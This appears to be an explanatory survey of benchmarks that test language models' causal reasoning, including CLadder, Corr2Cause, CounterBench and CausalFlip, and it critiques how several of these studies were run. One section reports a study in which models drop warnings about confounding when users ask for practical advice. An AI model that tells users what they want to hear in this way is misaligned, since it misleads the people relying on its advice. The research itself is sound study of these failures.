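To test what models rely on, Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the graph from each question, then the background conditions, then both. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five frontier models.

Without its graph, the question about tutoring has no definite answer. If tutoring caused students to fall behind, instead of the other way round, the same seven numbers would mean that tutoring lowers the pass rate from 67.5 to 55 percent. A model that answers yes without the graph has made an assumption about which causes which.

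The assumption may be sensible, though, because "behind at the start of the year" suggests that the problem came before the tutoring, and a person would probably read it that way too. CLadder's stories often involve familiar causes and effects, so a model might reconstruct the missing graph from general knowledge and then calculate correctly. The small drop in accuracy shows that models don't need the stated graph, but they may still be using some causal model. A better test would keep the story and state a graph that reverses the answer.

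In separate runs, Clarke and colleagues also deleted the first probability, the second probability and all of the probabilities, which should make the answer impossible to calculate. They expected accuracy to fall to 50 percent, but the models remained 11 to 21 points above chance.

However, a good guesser would score above 50 percent even with a number missing. If the question about tutoring omits the 80 percent but keeps the 90 percent, the missing number is more likely to be below 90 than above it, so guessing that tutoring helps would usually be right. Deleting every number is a stricter test, but some CLadder questions contain no probabilities to begin with, and others can be answered from the graph. The models may also have guessed from the stories.

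A model can earn credit on CLadder for answering a question when it should say that it doesn't have enough information. This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show what the model does when the question includes the numbers needed to answer it.

In the audit, Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 one question 100 times, and it answered correctly every time. When they removed "hard" from "hard-working", its accuracy fell to about 0 percent. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, GPT-5.2 was right only 8 percent of the time, and deleting any of several unimportant words raised its accuracy to nearly 100 percent.

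No reasonable method to solve the problem would depend on the word "hard". But both are "marginal" questions, which ask whether an outcome is more likely than not overall. For the school, 62.5 percent of students pass, so the answer would be yes. This is a rung 1 question that requires a weighted average but no causal reasoning.

The result also appears to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which scored 75 percent on marginal questions. With reasoning it scored 99 percent, so questions that it nearly always gets wrong must be rare in that setting. If a model has to estimate a weighted average in one step, and the average is close to the cut-off, a tiny change in wording could flip the answer. The experiment shows that direct answers are fragile, but explaining the scores above 90 percent would require repeating it with reasoning turned on.

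### A conflict over CounterBench

A language model that can reason about causes should also do well on similar questions from a different generator. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, no better than guessing, while a random forest scored 79.1 percent.

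Other published scores do not all agree with this. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the test, also found that most models were close to random guessing. But in the same paper, results improved significantly with CoIn, a method that guides a model through repeated reasoning and backtracking. A score near 50 percent on these questions therefore doesn't mean that the model is unable to answer them.

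More recent models have done well on CounterBench. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran six frontier models on it for comparison with their own audit, and the models scored between 76.7 and 85.7 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6 percent on CounterBench, but on the audit it scored 51.9 percent without reasoning and 50.3 percent with it.

A gap of more than 30 points for the same model must come largely from how the two teams ran the test. Clarke and colleagues used what they describe as a one-word prompt. If this made models answer immediately, it would explain why those without reasoning scored low. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance when they could reason before answering, so the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

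Other faults could also produce scores near 50 percent. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers. The same would happen if a program misread the model's answers or matched them to the wrong questions. Random errors throughout CounterBench's answer key are not a plausible cause, because nobody could then score 84 percent. The obvious next step is to publish each model's individual answers and run both teams' prompts on the same questions.

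The scores from Wang and colleagues also need checking. Four of their six percentages cannot come from a single pass through the 1,200 questions in the audit. The researchers may have used a sample, averaged several runs or left out some responses.

The forest's score is also hard to interpret, because Clarke and colleagues don't specify which questions they trained it on. If they trained it on CLadder, its 79 percent on CounterBench's counterfactuals is odd, given that it scored 49 percent on CLadder's own deterministic ones. The result would also mean that shortcuts can carry over from one test to the other, so a high score that failed to carry over would not be a sign that a model uses shortcuts. If they trained it on CounterBench, its score shows that CounterBench has patterns of its own, but not whether shortcuts carry over from CLadder.

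Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models do not rely on the same transferable features as the forest. The results by question type fit this conclusion, which makes the forest a poor explanation of how language models answer. The forest's performance is still a good reason to want a better test. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping generators private, or always reporting the score of a simple classifier trained on the public data. Either would make future scores easier to interpret.

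### Rung collapse

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) defines rung collapse as the shortcut of answering a question on one rung with reasoning that is valid only on a lower one. The most common example is answering a question about an intervention with evidence about an association. A language model would do this if it answered that tutoring lowers the chance of passing because students with tutoring pass less often.

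Rung collapse can still produce a correct answer. If tutoring were equally common in both groups of students, the association and the effect of the intervention would be identical, and a model that confused them would still get full marks. Chang and Geng point out that training that rewards only correct answers can therefore reinforce the faulty reasoning.

*CausalT5k* contains 1,360 rung 2 cases meant to expose the problem. In each, an association suggests a causal claim, but the correct answer is that the claim is not justified. In a typical case from the wider collection, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and better training. A model that accepts the claim that the ball improves scores counts as having collapsed.

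The rates were as follows:

| Model | Rung collapse (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.5 |

These are just error rates. Because the correct verdict is always negative, any wrong answer counts as rung collapse, whatever reasoning led to it. A program that rejected every claim would have a rung-collapse rate of zero. Over-rejection is a realistic concern, because on a separate set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96 percent of the invalid claims but also 60 percent of the valid ones.

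The rate also depends on the prompt. When Chang and Geng reran Llama 3.3 70B with updated prompts on 1,101 cases, its rate fell from 15.1 percent to 3.8 percent. That drop is larger than the gap between the rates of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2.

*CausalT5k* also reports an experiment that covered models' explanations as well as their verdicts. In 1,000 rung 2 cases, five models pointed out a flaw, such as confounding, between 77 and 91 percent of the time. But in about half of all cases, they pointed out the flaw and then ignored it in their final answer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so in 55 percent of cases, although it had the lowest rate of rung collapse. A test that marks only the final yes or no would miss this conflict within a response. The two experiments used different cases and grading, so neither rate is a general measure of how often a model confuses the rungs.

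### What CLadder misses by marking answers separately

CLadder has a related limitation. It marks each answer against the supplied model and never compares a language model's answers with each other. Suppose a model answers three questions about the school: does tutoring raise the pass rate for students as a whole, for those who had it, and for those who didn't? The correct answer is yes each time, and the effects are 15, 18.75 and 12.5 points. The effect on students as a whole is an average of the other two, weighted by the size of the groups:

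0.4 × 18.75 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 15

If a model answers yes, no and no, its answers contradict each other, because the average effect can't be positive when the effect on neither group is. If it answers no, no and yes, its answers are consistent, since tutoring might harm the students who had it by more than it would help the others. Both models get the same score, one out of three. A model that answers no every time is also consistent, but it scores zero.

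Even regrouping CLadder's answers would not reveal this contradiction, because none of its ten question types covers the untreated group. Its yes-or-no format hides other contradictions. A model that calculates pass rates of 70 and 55 percent gives the same answer as one that calculates 95 and 5, so nobody can check the numbers against the limits Tian and Pearl derived.

A high score limits how often a language model can contradict itself, because correct answers about the same causal model are always consistent with each other. GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 5.3 percent of CLadder's questions wrong. If we sorted its answers into groups of three, each about a single causal model, at most 16 percent of the groups could contain an error, and only those groups could contain a contradiction. With groups of ten, the limit would be 53 percent. GPT-4 got 38 percent of the questions wrong in 2023, so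 every group of three could contain an error.

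## Corr2Cause: inferring causes from correlations

A Corr2Cause question states which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the language model has to decide whether a causal claim must then be true. Unlike a CLadder question, it doesn't state which variables affect which. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated more than 200,000 of these questions for *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* The variables have names such as A and B, so knowledge of the real world doesn't help.

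### When correlations determine the arrows

Suppose A, B and C form a closed system, meaning no hidden variable affects them. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

A and B are independent, so no arrow connects them, and their correlations with C must come from direct arrows. That leaves four possible graphs.

| Graph | A and B overall | A and B when C is held fixed |
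|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C ← B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C → B | correlated | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | correlated |

A and B are independent overall only if C is their common effect, so A must cause C and the answer is yes. For example, when two dice are rolled, each correlates with the total, but knowing one die doesn't help you predict the other unless you also know the total.

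Suppose instead that all three variables correlate, but A and B are independent when C is held fixed. Both chains fit this premise, and so does the graph in which C is a common cause of A and B. A directly causes C in only one of these three graphs. The claim might be true, but it does not follow from the premise, so the correct answer is no.

Graphs that imply the same independencies form a Markov equivalence class, and correlations and independencies alone are not enough to distinguish them. Corr2Cause counts a claim as valid only if it holds in every graph in the class.

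If A and B are correlated and are the only variables in a closed system, neither "A causes B" nor "B causes A" follows. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn this case into a story about ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the correlation doesn't establish that ice cream sales affect attendance, but it explained that hot weather could be behind both. That explanation is sensible in real life, but it's wrong here because the system has no third variable. The correct reason is that attendance might affect sales.

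The answer key also assumes faithfulness, which the questions don't mention. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, never because effects happen to cancel out. The reversing drug in the two-coin example violates this assumption, since it changes every patient's outcome, yet treatment and outcome are independent. If such cases are allowed, answering no could be defensible for some questions where the key has yes.

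### Six claims about every pair

Jin and colleagues generated every loop-free graph with two to six variables, treating graphs that differ only in their variables' names as the same. This gave 6,325 graphs in 2,376 equivalence classes. For every pair of variables in every class, they wrote six claims:

- A directly causes B.
- B directly causes A.
- A causes something else which causes B.
- B is a cause for A, but not a direct one.
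- A and B have a common effect.
- A and B have a common cause.

The 2,207 classes with six variables have 15 pairs each, so they account for 198,630 of the 207,972 questions.

Few of the claims are valid. Only three of the 90 questions with three variables have the answer yes, and all three come from the common-effect graph. Their claims are that A directly causes C, that B directly causes C, and that A and B have a common effect. In the test set of 1,162 questions, about 15 percent of the answers are yes, so a program that always answered no would be right about 85 percent of the time.

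For this reason, researchers report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of valid claims to which it answers yes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is usually multiplied by 100. A program that always answers no has a recall of zero and therefore an F1 of zero.

### Early scores

GPT-4 scored 29.1 in 2023, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.4, the highest of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested without further training.

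Random guessing is too low a baseline here, though, because the guesser accepted only 31 percent of the valid claims. A coin toss would accept half of them and score about 23. GPT-3 Curie accepted every claim and scored 26.4, less than three points below GPT-4.

GPT-4 rejected every claim of direct causation, including the valid ones. It accepted every valid claim of a common cause but also most of the invalid ones, so fewer than 12 percent of the common-cause claims it accepted were valid. GPT-4 may have been applying the rule that correlation does not imply causation without checking whether the premise was an exception.

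Jin and colleagues prompted the models to answer only yes or no, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. They also tried giving GPT-3.5 two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. GPT-3.5's score rose from 21.7 to 25.4, still below the score for always answering yes.

### Rewording the claims and renaming the variables

Further training on Corr2Cause greatly raised scores. To find out what the models had learned, Jin and colleagues changed the test questions without changing the correct answers. They reworded the claims, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y.

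| Model after training on Corr2Cause | Original F1 | Claims reworded | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |

Jin and colleagues describe RoBERTa's drop of 39.3 points as the largest from rewording, but by their own figures LLaMA2-7B dropped by 40.7.

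The models had probably learned shortcuts. Phrases such as "a cause for" and "a direct one" appear mostly in claims that don't follow from the correlations, as do some containing particular variable letters, such as "for D but". When the variables were renamed, RoBERTa accepted only 18 percent of the valid claims worded "is a cause for … but not a direct one", down from 100 percent. We would expect this drop if the model had learned to associate that wording with invalid claims.

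These results are evidence of instability, since scores could not fall so far unless many answers changed. F1 scores don't show how many changed, because they compare each set of answers with the key, not with each other. The models tested were also small or old and had special training, so the results are weak evidence of how current models respond to new names and wording. Researchers have since studied this problem on other benchmarks.

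### The PC algorithm in four prompts

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard procedure for questions like these. It works out an equivalence class from a list of independencies. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) guided language models through the algorithm in four steps.

Suppose A and B are independent, D is independent of both when C is held fixed, and every other pair of variables is correlated. Does A cause another variable that causes D?

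1. **Find the connections.** Draw a line between every pair of variables, then remove the line between any two that are independent, either overall or when other variables are held fixed. The lines A–B, A–D and B–D disappear, which leaves A–C, B–C and C–D.
2. **Find the common effects.** Look for two unconnected variables with a shared neighbour. If they are independent without holding the neighbour fixed, the neighbour is their common effect. This is true of A and B, so A → C ← B. It is not true of A and D, which are independent only when C is held fixed.
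3. **Add the arrows that must follow.** If a line's direction is still open, check whether one direction would create a loop or a new common effect. An arrow from D to C would make C a common effect of A and D, which the independencies exclude, so C → D. The general versions of these checks are called Meek's rules.
4. **Judge the claim.** Check it in every graph that remains. Here there is only one graph, and A causes C, which causes D, so the answer is yes.

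Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar first put all four steps into one prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 66.3, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. The researchers then gave each step its own prompt and passed its result to the next step. The scores rose to 83.8 for o3-mini and 79.8 for DeepSeek-R1.

The percentages for o3-mini imply that with one prompt it accepted 113 of the 180 valid claims and 48 invalid ones. With four prompts, it accepted 140 valid claims and 14 invalid ones.

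Most of the remaining errors came late in the process. On a scale from 0 to 1, o3-mini's F1 was 1.00 for the connections, 0.99 for the common effects, 0.95 for the remaining arrows and 0.84 for the final verdict. It usually worked out the graphs correctly but sometimes misjudged what followed from them.

Splitting the task into steps also increased o3-mini's output from about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, so some of the improvement may come from more computation and not from the steps themselves. The single prompt also described the algorithm, so the gap between o3-mini's 66.3 and GPT-4's 29.1 reflects a better prompt as well as a better model.

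Two other methods also have a model work out the causal structure before it answers. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) divided the PC algorithm into eight prompts with worked examples. This improved the scores of five language models. Unlike the scores of the specially trained models, these held up when the researchers reworded the claims or renamed the variables, though most were below 50, according to Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar.

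In *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025), Qwen3-32B scored 32.7 when it answered directly and 48.3 when it first wrote out the correlations as a graph. The paper's percentages imply that, with the graph, the model accepted 118 valid claims instead of 61, but also 191 invalid ones instead of 132. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that the graph substantially reduced false positives. The model's accuracy stayed at 78 percent, lower than that of a program that always answers no.

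### Scores from 2026

Researchers still use Corr2Cause. For example, *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) includes it among seven tests of how well causal training carries over to new kinds of question. But there are few scores for the newest language models, and the most striking scores from 2026 are unreliable.

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports Corr2Cause scores of 34.2 for GLM-5.1 and 32.8 for Qwen3-30B when the models answered directly. The scores rose to 93.2 and 92.1 with a new method, in which the language model proposes several graphs and then answers questions about interventions, such as whether C would change if someone set A to a new value. A separate program uses the answers to pick the most probable graph.

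The premise often does not settle these questions. If A → C → B and A ← C → B both fit, the premise does not determine whether setting A would change C. A method that picks one of these graphs can therefore be expected to accept claims that hold only in that graph, even though the correct answer to them is no. Roy and Parbhoo treat a chain and a common cause as requiring opposite answers, but the two graphs are equivalent, so they have the same premise and the same correct answers.

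The reported numbers also have problems. The stated size of the test set, 7,524, is the number of five-variable training questions in the original data. The accuracy of GLM-5.1 with the new method is 97.1 percent in one table and 94.1 percent in another. Roy and Parbhoo also created a harder test with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100 percent.

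The score of 83.8 for o3-mini is therefore better evidence of what language models can do, though it is probably out of date. A current model that can run code could implement the PC algorithm and run it.

### Can A cause B and B cause A?

Corr2Cause was designed to measure agreement with an answer key, but its questions could also test internal consistency. For every pair of variables, the data include both "A directly causes B" and "B directly causes A". If both claims followed from a premise, every causal graph that fits the premise would contain a loop between A and B, which these graphs cannot have. So a language model that answers yes to both for the same premise contradicts itself, whatever the premise is. Answering no to both is consistent, because the premise may not determine the direction.

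The other claims can be used for more consistency checks. To be consistent, a model that accepts that A directly causes C and that B directly causes C must also accept that A and B have a common effect. It also cannot accept all three of the claims that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, which together form a three-variable loop like the one in Halpern's example.

No published study appears to have scored Corr2Cause for contradictions about causal direction. If a model accepts both that A causes B and that B causes A, at least one of those answers is wrong, so the number of invalid claims it accepts limits how many such contradictions it can have made. In the test set, o3-mini accepted 48 invalid claims with one prompt and 14 with four prompts, so it contradicted itself about direction on at most 48 and 14 pairs, respectively.

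GPT-4 never contradicted itself in this way in 2023, because it rejected every claim of direct causation, including the true ones. GPT-3 Curie accepted every claim, so it contradicted itself on every pair for which it was asked about both directions. A joint score would have separated the two models more clearly than F1, which was 29.1 for GPT-4 and 26.4 for GPT-3 Curie.

Such contradictions also arise outside Corr2Cause, when researchers ask language models about real variables. *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (2024) includes a follow-up prompt for a model that has claimed that two variables directly affect each other. The prompt explains that this is impossible and asks which effect is stronger. Choosing one effect removes the contradiction, but the choice may still be wrong.

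*Causal Order* (2023) describes a method that asks about three variables at a time and requires each answer to contain no loops. Combining the answers can still produce a loop, which a separate algorithm then removes. *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (2024) assumes that a model's answers will contradict each other. It measures how stable the answers are when the same question comes up repeatedly, then looks for the causal orders that best fit them.

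These methods repair inconsistent answers, but a rate of inconsistency would be more useful for comparing models. *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery* (2024) reports one for questions about independence. If A is independent of B, then B is independent of A, so swapping the variables should never change the answer. GPT-4 gave the same answer both ways in 87 percent of cases, but it answered "no" more than 70 percent of the time. This makes the 87 percent less impressive, because a model that answered "no" to 70 percent of questions at random would give the same answer both ways 58 percent of the time.

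Newer models also make errors that could lead to contradictions about direction. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that language models often recognise that two variables are related but get the direction wrong, or mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. They therefore claim many direct effects that don't exist, and their answers shift with the prompt. Asking whether each variable in a pair causes the other would easily reveal some of these errors without an answer key, because a model that says yes both times contradicts itself.

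### Caution that disappears when someone wants advice

Corr2Cause explicitly requires models to judge whether a causal conclusion follows. A manager who wants advice about some figures is unlikely to ask for that judgment, and language models may not offer it unprompted.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. None of the scenarios had enough evidence for a causal conclusion. In one, firms that used AI had labour costs 15 percent lower on average, but they also differed in size and industry. Each prompt had two versions, one asking for an academic examination of the causal relationships and the other for practical advice, usually in a form that the user could present to management.

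An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounding factor or reverse causation. Each model answered every version ten times.

| Model | Cautious when asked to analyse (%) | Cautious when asked to advise (%) | Cautious after a follow-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
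| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Okumura tested the follow-up in a separate run. It asked the model to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships" but did not mention any particular problem with the evidence, so the models must already have been able to identify the problems.

How cautious the answers were depended heavily on what the user asked for. In one scenario, the user asked how the company should judge the evidence, and 34 of the 40 answers were cautious. In the other five, the user asked for a recommendation or for help making the case, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference only after the experiment, and because only one scenario used the more open kind of request, its topic might explain part of the difference.

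Okumura attributes the drop to a conflict between being helpful and being honest. At least some of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models discussed causation when the user brought it up. The academic prompt and the follow-up both mentioned causal relationships, while the request for advice did not. A fairer comparison would mention causation in the request for advice.

An incautious answer also does not always contradict a cautious one. A model contradicts itself if it says in one conversation that the data cannot show that AI cut costs and in another that AI did cut costs, but not if it only leaves out the warning in the second. The experiment scored answers from 0 to 3, and its caution rates group answers scored 0, which treated the correlation as causal without reservation, with those scored 1, which expressed a vague reservation.

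The average scores imply that, when asked for advice, Claude Opus 4.7 treated the correlation as causal without reservation in 4 to 15 of its 60 answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 36 to 40. Outright conflict with the academic answers was therefore common for Gemini, but much rarer for Opus than its caution rate of 18 percent suggests.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. In a blind check of 50 of Opus's answers, Okumura agreed with 90 percent of the grades. All the prompts were in Japanese and all the scenarios were about AI in business, so the rates may differ for a patient asking about a drug or an official asking about a tax.

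## Renamed variables, reworded questions and familiar beliefs

If a causal question about smoking and cancer states everything needed to answer it, renaming the variables X₁ and X₂ doesn't change the correct answer, because the causal graph and the probabilities stay the same. If a language model's answer flips, at least one of its two answers depended on something other than the causal structure. The renamed Corr2Cause questions test models in this way, and specially trained models lost much of their accuracy on them.

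An answer that stays the same after rewording is weaker evidence than one that flips, because a model can be wrong both times for the same reason. Comparing accuracy before and after rewording can also miss most of the flips, since flips to the right answer cancel out flips to the wrong one. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on non-causal factual and mathematical questions. They put each question in several wordings, checked that the wordings meant the same, and turned off random sampling. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23 percent of questions, a model's most common result across the wordings differed from its result on the original. A similar rate of flips on causal questions might therefore be unrelated to causal reasoning.

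### Caliper: symbols in place of names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) used a program to replace the variable names in CLadder questions with X₁, X₂ and so on, in order of appearance, leaving the numbers and the other words unchanged. They used 1,500 questions about familiar things, 500 from each rung, and five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. They also report rung 2 scores for nine larger open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had to answer yes or no immediately.

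| | Familiar names (% correct) | Symbols (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Rung 1, five small models | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Rung 2, five small models | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| Rung 2, nine larger models | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Rung 3, five small models | 56.0 | 53.4 |

Yu and Zhou argue that symbols don't simply make questions harder, because accuracy on rung 1 didn't fall. But the small models were already at chance on rung 1 with familiar names, so harder questions wouldn't have lowered their accuracy. The same problem affects a second check, in which the drop on rung 2 vanished for CLadder questions that use made-up words. Three of the five models already scored near chance on those questions before any renaming, and the other two gave the same answer almost every time.

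The low scores on made-up words are more informative than the absence of a drop. Made-up words keep a sentence grammatical and leave the probabilities unchanged, yet the small models scored barely above chance. The little accuracy these models had seems to have come mostly from familiar words.

The results by topic are also consistent with this. Accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but rose by 9 on questions about water. A model that answered from its general knowledge of vaccines would show this pattern.

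These scores are for models that answer without reasoning first. Yu and Zhou also tested DeepSeek-R1, which does reason first. Its score on CLadder dropped by only 3.2 points, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. They did not test closed models such as GPT-5.5.

They also do not report how many CLadder answers flipped. On rung 2, the small models' averages are consistent with any share from 7.6 to 84 percent. The share would be 7.6 percent if every flip was from right to wrong, and 84 percent if most of those flips were offset by flips from wrong to right.

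One of the printed examples shows how hard it is to rename variables cleanly. In it, doctors assign a drug treatment to some patients. Of the patients not assigned the treatment, 30 percent have freckles and 18 percent take all their assigned drugs. Of those assigned it, 29 percent have freckles and 59 percent take the drugs. The question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles.

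If the assignment affects freckles only through the drugs, and shares no causes with freckles, we can divide one difference by the other:

(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.024

The estimated effect is a slight decrease, so the correct answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B gave that answer with 99.5 percent confidence, but after the renaming it answered yes with 52.7 percent confidence.

Yu and Zhou suggest that the model confidently answered no because a drug causing freckles is implausible. They may well be right, but the changed answer doesn't establish this, because the two questions are different. The program replaced "drug" with X₁, "treatment" with X₂ and "freckles" with X₃, but the renamed question ends "increase the chance of X₂?" As printed, it is about treatment, not freckles. "Drug treatment" also became "X₁ X₂", which looks like two variables. Another renamed question reads, "Will X₂ coffee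 increase the chance of ringing X₁?"

### When a name is part of the evidence

Even a grammatical renaming can remove information a careful reader would use. As printed, neither version of the freckles question states the causal graph. The original words let us guess that the assignment led patients to take the drugs and not the other way round, but the symbols give us much less basis for that guess. A language model that changes its answer after losing this clue hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, because its two answers could fit different causal models.

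The objection is strongest against Caliper's most dramatic results, in which the nine larger models lost 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE, two tests of everyday reasoning. The tests supply no causal model or probabilities, and the program replaced every noun. If "the ice cream sat in the sun" becomes "the X₁ sat in the X₂", nobody can tell whether X₁ melted. On e-CARE, the rate of flips from right to wrong rose from 21 percent when the program replaced at most two nouns to 37 percent when it replaced eight or more. Yu and Zhou take this as a sign that models depend on familiar words, but we would expect the same from a perfect reasoner who was losing the facts needed to answer.

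The objection is weaker for CLadder. After seeing five example questions with answers, Qwen2.5-14B got 72 percent of the renamed rung 2 questions right, more than the 64 percent it got with familiar names and no examples. So many renamed questions must still contain enough information to predict the answer. However, they still allow CLadder's shortcuts, such as comparing the first two probabilities, and the examples could have taught the model to use one.

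A better test would state every arrow in the question and use unfamiliar but grammatical names. People could then answer both versions, which would show how much harder the renaming makes the question for someone who follows the structure.

### CausalFlip: similar words, opposite answers

Another approach is to keep the words nearly the same and change the correct answer. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of questions that a model will get wrong if it relies on similar wording. In one pair, the correct answer is no when the question is whether rising umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and yes when the question is whether the monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams.

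Other pairs reverse the answers so that a model doesn't learn that the first form always means no. For example, typing practice improves typing speed during city budget week, and budget week affects neither. The questions also come in two phrasings, a direct question and a statement for the model to accept or reject. The sets cover chains and common effects as well as common causes.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one question from each pair and tested it on the other.

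| Training | Common cause (% correct) | Chain (% correct) | Common effect (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Answers and reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning gradually phased out | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

The scores in the second row hardly differ from those without training, which suggests that the model learned very little from the answers. Wang, Zhu and Li instead attribute the low scores to a reliance on similar wording, but a model that repeated the answer it had learned for the twin question would score zero, not 52 to 66 percent.

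Training on reasoning worked much better, though the reasoning may have revealed too much about the test answers. The training question for a common-cause pair comes with an explanation that X has no causal path to Y, and that adjusting for Z closes the back-door path between them. If X is umbrella sales and Z is the monsoon, this nearly answers the twin question in the test. The model could have memorised the structure for each set of events without learning to work out the structure of new ones. Testing it on events absent from training would show whether it can do so.

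The training was also fragile. Putting the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points with full reasoning and 9 points with phased-out reasoning.

### Whether the model has the answer but fails to give it

A model whose answers change with the wording might have the causal structure right and fail only to express it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, argue that this happens. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on questions whose answers agree with common sense, then tested it on 80 CLadder questions whose correct answers contradict common sense. Across nine open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe found the correct answer at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

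Two of the models answered yes to every question, and Mistral 7B answered yes to 95 percent. Since yes was the correct answer to 47.5 percent of the questions, a tendency to answer yes would lead a model to get about half of them wrong, as these models did. This explains the scores better than Ding and Zhang's interpretation that the models revert to common sense, because a model that always followed common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong.

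The probe may not have been detecting causal knowledge either. Its training questions came in pairs, asking whether one thing causes another and then the reverse, so it could have learned to recognise the form of the question. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this problem and rely on a more controlled test instead. In that test, both the probe and the models' own answers were right every time for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral 7B, so the large gap between them in the first test disappeared. A probe trained on one wording also averaged only 67 percent on other wordings.

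In another experiment, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. They replaced the model's internal state at the end of each question with its state from a similar question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, compared with 13 for a random replacement. However, they made the replacement in the model's last layer, just before it turns the state into a word, so the replacement probably just carried over the other question's yes-or-no answer.

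The best evidence for a failure of expression comes from changing the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26 percent of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 99 percent when it had to choose between an arrow from the first to the second and the reverse arrow. The second question is easier because it assumes that one of the arrows is correct. But a model that picks an arrow in one format and denies the effect in the other has still given conflicting answers, whatever its activations contain.

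Whether a model lacks knowledge or only fails to express it matters mainly for fixing the fault, since a failure of expression might need only a better answer format. Faghih and colleagues look for hidden knowledge by asking a question in several ways and checking whether any answer is right. This makes sense for open factual questions, which are hard to get right by luck, but not for yes-or-no questions, where a model guessing at random on each of six wordings would get at least one right 98 percent of the time.

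### Policies with surprising effects

Renaming variables removes familiar associations. Another method is to keep the associations and compare cases where they point to the right answer with cases where they don't. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 published findings about policies and classified 13 as obvious, 6 as ambiguous and 21 as counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive case, more parents collected their children late after Israeli daycare centres introduced fines for lateness.

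Four models answered every case ten times with each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers. Fourteen cases asked a yes-or-no question, and the models got 98.7 percent right. But the correct answer was no in all 14, so a program that always answered no would have got 100 percent. The other 26 cases asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy.

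| Prompt | All 26 cases (% correct) | The 8 counter-intuitive ones (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| Think step by step | 93.1 | 83.8 |
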